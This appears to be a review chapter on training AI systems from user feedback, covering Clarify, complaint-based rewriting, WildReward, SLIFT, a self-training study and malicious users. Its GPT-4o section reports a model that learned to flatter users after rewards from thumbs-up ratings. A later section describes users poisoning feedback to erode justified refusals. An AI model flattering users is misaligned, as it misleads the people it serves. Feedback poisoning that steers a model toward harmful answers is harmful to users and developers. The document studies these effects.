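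These scores probably understate how much storage can help a regular user. The new requests were not repeats of the old ones, whereas someone who asks about park locations every week might need the same correction each time. Li and colleagues were also testing storage as a rival to their own method. Storage also has advantages that the scores don't measure, since a user can read an entry and delete it if it is wrong, and a private memory keeps one person's mistakes from affecting other users.

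### Describing a fault that keeps coming back

A person who sees many of a model's errors together may notice what they have in common. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built a system that uses such observations to retrain image classifiers. A classifier that has mostly seen waterbirds on water, for instance, may learn to recognise the water and then fail on a duck in a forest. Clarify works in four steps:

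1. It shows the user images of one class, such as waterbirds, with the ones the model got right on one side and the ones it got wrong on the other.
2. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."
3. A separate model, CLIP, measures how well each image matches the user's words. Clarify shows the matching images and a score for how well the description separates errors from successes, so the user can try again with other words.
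4. Clarify divides the training images of that class into those that match the description and those that don't, then retrains the classifier's last layer on both groups.

The retraining minimises whichever group's average loss (a measure of error) is larger:

**loss = max(average loss on matching images, average loss on the rest)**

If the loss is 0.9 for waterbirds in forests and 0.1 for the other groups, training concentrates on that first group. The classifier can't reach a low loss by recognising water, because its loss on waterbirds in forests would stay high.

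Lee and colleagues had 26 non-experts use Clarify on two sets of images, Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits in CelebA. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each set. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the group of images it gets wrong most often, such as waterbirds on land.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
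|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary, with classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average non-expert | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best non-expert | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Using only a short phrase, the best non-expert roughly matched Group DRO, a method that needs a label for each image's group, such as whether the background is land or water. The average non-expert did less well. On Waterbirds, they gained 6.4 points on the worst group but lost about 12 points in average accuracy. On CelebA, they gained far more on the worst group and lost only about 2 points in average accuracy.

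The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. The abstract of a 2023 workshop version, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, reports an average gain of 7.3% in worst-group accuracy across two datasets, while the 2024 paper reports 17.1%. The table shows gains over ordinary training of 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 52.6 on CelebA.

The averages in the table also somewhat overstate what users would achieve. Participants could submit several descriptions, and Lee and colleagues counted only the one that gave each person the highest worst-group accuracy. A real user would have to choose by the score on the screen, which is sometimes higher for a different description. Participants blamed the errors on "forest" and "men", which match known weaknesses of such classifiers, but also on "eyes" and "teeth".

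Lee and colleagues then used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and found 31 faults that they believe nobody had reported. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. They also tried retraining with keywords from an automatic method on several classes, but this did not help. So a person's description can add information that an automatic search misses, although the people in this test were experts.

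### Learning from approvals

Many users react to the answers they get, though most will never study a page of errors. Srinivasan Iyer and colleagues' 2017 method, described in the introduction, treats a query as correct if the user approves it and needs written labels only for the other queries.

This saves labels, but every wrong answer that a user approves becomes a bad training example. With the introduction's error rate *e*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, and assuming that users approve everything they don't object to, the share of approved answers that are wrong is:

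**e·(1 − d) / [e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·(1 − f)]**

With the introduction's invented values (*e* = 0.10, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05), about 5.5% of approved answers are wrong. If the system is wrong 80% of the time and *d* and *f* stay the same, about 68% of approved answers are wrong. Approvals are therefore most reliable when the system is good. The SPLASH calculations showed that objections become less reliable as a system improves.

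### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Users who complain often say more than that the answer was bad, and Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether this extra information improves training. They took requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collections of conversations described earlier, and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers. They gave it only the request in some cases, and in others added the original answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 new answers, either those written with the complaint or those written without it.

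GPT-4 scored the trained models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results for WildChat:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
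| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Including the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered both on WildBench, where Vicuna scored worse than it had with no training. With the LMSYS conversations, including the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score slightly, left Mistral's unchanged, and lowered their WildBench scores by 4.2 and 7.5 points. Much of the improvement in the table came from imitating a better model. Training on new answers to random requests, without any feedback, raised Mistral's WildBench score by 75 points.

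Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow them less closely. If someone asks for a soup recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, a new answer that addresses the complaint will be vegan, but the training example pairs it with the original request, which didn't ask for a vegan recipe. A model that imitates many such answers will learn to add things that most people didn't ask for.

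An automatic scorer gave similar results. Given only the original request, it scored the answer written with feedback higher 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint. Some of the penalty on WildBench may also come from the judge, since judge models often fail to detect a repair and give higher scores for polish instead.

Praise was also hard to use. In both collections, requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. They were also the lowest in quality in LMSYS, but the highest in WildChat. Liu and colleagues also tried KTO, a method that trains a model towards answers that drew praise and away from answers that drew complaints. Using it with either collection lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

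### Turning reactions into grades

Peng and colleagues used users' replies only to grade the chatbot's answers. They had a language model sort the replies into four levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and trained a reward model called WildReward to predict the level from the conversation and the answer. WildReward can therefore score new answers as the chatbot produces them, before any user has seen them.

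To test this, they had Llama 3.1 8B write eight answers to each request and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Its average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Using ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, in the same way raised it to 60.4, so about half of the gain didn't depend on users' reactions. The gain nearly vanished when Llama wrote all its answers before training began instead of writing new ones during training.

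WildReward's reward models also did consistently better when the same number of training examples came from ten times as many users. A reward model trained on examples from a few frequent users might learn their particular tastes.

### Separating corrections from preferences

Li and colleagues kept the content of the feedback but divided it by how widely it should apply. Their method, SLIFT, splits a user's message into separate points and sorts them into three kinds. A "Fix" is something every good answer to the request needs, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as explaining the idea with a kitchen analogy. Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is "Null", and SLIFT doesn't train on it.

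SLIFT uses Fixes to change the model's ordinary behaviour. The original model is given the Fix and predicts each next word of the old answer, and SLIFT trains an add-on to make the same predictions without the Fix. A second add-on, trained on Specs, takes a request and a new answer and either keeps the answer or specifies a refinement.

When Li and colleagues applied SLIFT to real feedback from Peng and colleagues' collection, only about 19% of the points were Fixes, while around 43% were Specs and 38% were Null. Training on this feedback raised Ministral's score on a test of following instructions by 3.8 points and its score on open-ended requests by 2.5, and left its knowledge almost unchanged. On MemoryBench, where the feedback was simulated, SLIFT raised the average score from 49.17 to 55.85 for Qwen and from 49.81 to 53.22 for Ministral.

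The add-on for optional refinements also needed training examples in which the answer should stay unchanged. Without them, Ministral's score for following instructions fell to 57.6, about 8 points below the untrained model. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation for the losses on WildBench, since in both cases the model followed someone's preference where it didn't apply.

The three teams disagree about how useful the content of feedback is. Peng and colleagues improved a model after reducing each reaction to a grade. Li and colleagues got gains from the details, but Liu and colleagues found that the details could do harm. Nobody has compared the three methods directly. Li and colleagues left WildReward's training method out of their comparison because they were using WildReward as a judge. They did train on whole rewritten answers, which is closer to Liu and colleagues' approach, but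 both models then scored slightly lower on MemoryBench than before training. The most likely explanation is that details help when developers can separate general corrections from personal preferences, and that a grade is safer when they can't.

Li and colleagues compared real and simulated feedback by asking a model whether each piece was relevant, supported, specific and possible to act on. In the simulated conversations, 97.0% of tasks had feedback that met all four conditions, compared with 50.4% in the real ones. A method that works with a simulated user may therefore get usable feedback on only about half as many tasks after release, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on simulated users.

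### Thanks for a failed task

Training on reactions can also go wrong slowly, as each round builds on the last. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. Across 127 runs of up to a year, the study compared four ways of choosing those attempts: the true outcome, the user's verdict, the model's own assessment, or a separate model's interpretation of the user's reaction.

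Most runs used a simulated online shop, with scores out of 100. Untrained models scored about 13. Models that learned from the true outcome reached 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that learned from their own assessments of their work reached 55 in a week, then fell to 27 by the end of the second. Giving them the user's words as well did not prevent the fall, and after a year of this training the average score was 5.

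A separate model for interpreting reactions worked better, but polite reactions could mislead it. Kongsilp made the simulated shoppers more realistic, so some thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. One version of the interpreter classified these thanks as success. In three of the five runs with that version, the assistant learned from one to three of these failures on the first night and then stopped buying things altogether. This ruined its scores because completing a purchase was the main skill to learn in the shop.

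A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and departures for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored 53 to 60, close to the scores of the models that learned from the true outcome. But clear verdicts were rare, so those four runs learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why they fell, since hardly any of what they learned was wrong.

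Even a perfect interpretation of the user's feedback can't help if the user doesn't know what happened. Kongsilp tested this with a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings or orders in a database that the customer never sees. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights, and the agent failed. The customer replied, "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide. That is all I needed." The interpreter correctly read this as satisfaction, so the system used the failed attempt as an example to learn from.

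Across six such runs, the interpreter accepted 444 conversations, and 355 of them (80%) were failures. Choosing conversations at random would have been about as bad, since the larger model completed only 25% of the airline tasks and 11% of the retail tasks in tests before any training. The customers' thanks gave almost no information about whether the agent had done the job.

The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. False lessons can't explain the whole drop, because models trained only on real successes also fell, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was clearer on airline tasks, where models that learned from the true outcome finished at 35% and those that learned from customers finished at 2%.

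The study has other limits. It has one author, who is affiliated with the company that funded it, and all the users were simulated. The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and larger models may judge their own work better. Most models that learned from anything except the true outcome also received second attempts and an extra form of training, so the judge wasn't the only difference. These limits matter less for the 80% figure than for the falls in performance, because the figure depends mainly on what the customer could see.

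### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

A similar problem affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, and withdrew the update after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

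OpenAI also used thumbs data to test the update on a small group of users before releasing it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but positive results from users persuaded the company to go ahead. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter them, and a test based on the same kind of ratings will count this as an improvement. OpenAI needed a separate measure of sycophancy to catch the problem.

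The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the flattery. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with flattery that people tire of, but a user who never discovers an error can stay satisfied with a wrong answer.

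### People who mislead on purpose

Some users want to make the model worse, or to make it do something its developers have forbidden. They could praise harmful answers or complain whenever the model refuses a dangerous request. Even a little of this feedback may matter. Peng and colleagues corrected roughly 572 complaints about justified refusals, only 0.3% of their training examples. When they trained the reward model without those corrections, its accuracy at preferring a justified refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

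However, the corrections also lowered the reward model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The complaints weren't necessarily malicious, and Peng and colleagues measured this effect in the reward model, not in a chatbot trained with it. But the result suggests that a few hundred people with the same aim could noticeably influence how cautious a chatbot is.

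Meta had to consider malicious users in 2022, when it released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that it planned to improve with feedback. Its researchers found that judging users by all their messages worked better than judging each message separately, because people who give malicious feedback tend to do it repeatedly. Developers could also limit how many examples they take from each person, which should make the examples more varied too. Neither method would stop someone who opens many accounts.

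Another safeguard is to have a model check whether each complaint is justified, as Peng and colleagues did for refusals. This works best when the model has clear rules or facts to check against. If it has the same gaps in knowledge as the chatbot, it may approve a plausible lie or reject a valid correction.

### When words can replace labels

Free-form feedback can replace labels when it describes the user's own preferences, such as wanting names instead of addresses. A system can store that correction and use it for the same person, but it is a less reliable label for other people. A user's correction on a question of fact may be wrong, so someone has to check it before it can serve as a label.

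With Clarify, a description can also replace the background labels that Group DRO requires for every bird picture. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that people took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully and 10.2 minutes for a harder set of characters. At the faster rate, labelling the backgrounds of 5,000 pictures would take nearly four hours, compared with 2.7 minutes for an average Clarify session. But Clarify still needs the correct class of every picture to show users which ones the model got wrong.

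Written rules can also reduce the number of labels needed. Murty and colleagues found that developers might need as many as 100 labelled examples to match a handful of rules. If those examples took as long to label as the digits, the work would take four to five minutes, so rules save little time when labels are easy to produce. They would save much more for something like a database query, which takes an expert far longer to write. But SPLASH's annotators took six minutes per item, so corrections aren't always quick either.

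When a user can tell that an answer is wrong but doesn't know the right one, an expert can only use the feedback to choose which answers to check. This can still save a lot of work. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and, at the rates given in the introduction, users object to 50 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. An expert who checks those 95 answers will find 50 errors, but would have to check about 500 randomly chosen answers to find as many.

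But the expert would never see the other 50 errors, and a model trained only on the errors users noticed may keep making the others. So developers also need to check a random sample of the answers that nobody complained about. An expert who checked 100 of the 905 such answers in this example would expect to find five or six errors, enough to roughly estimate how many errors users miss.
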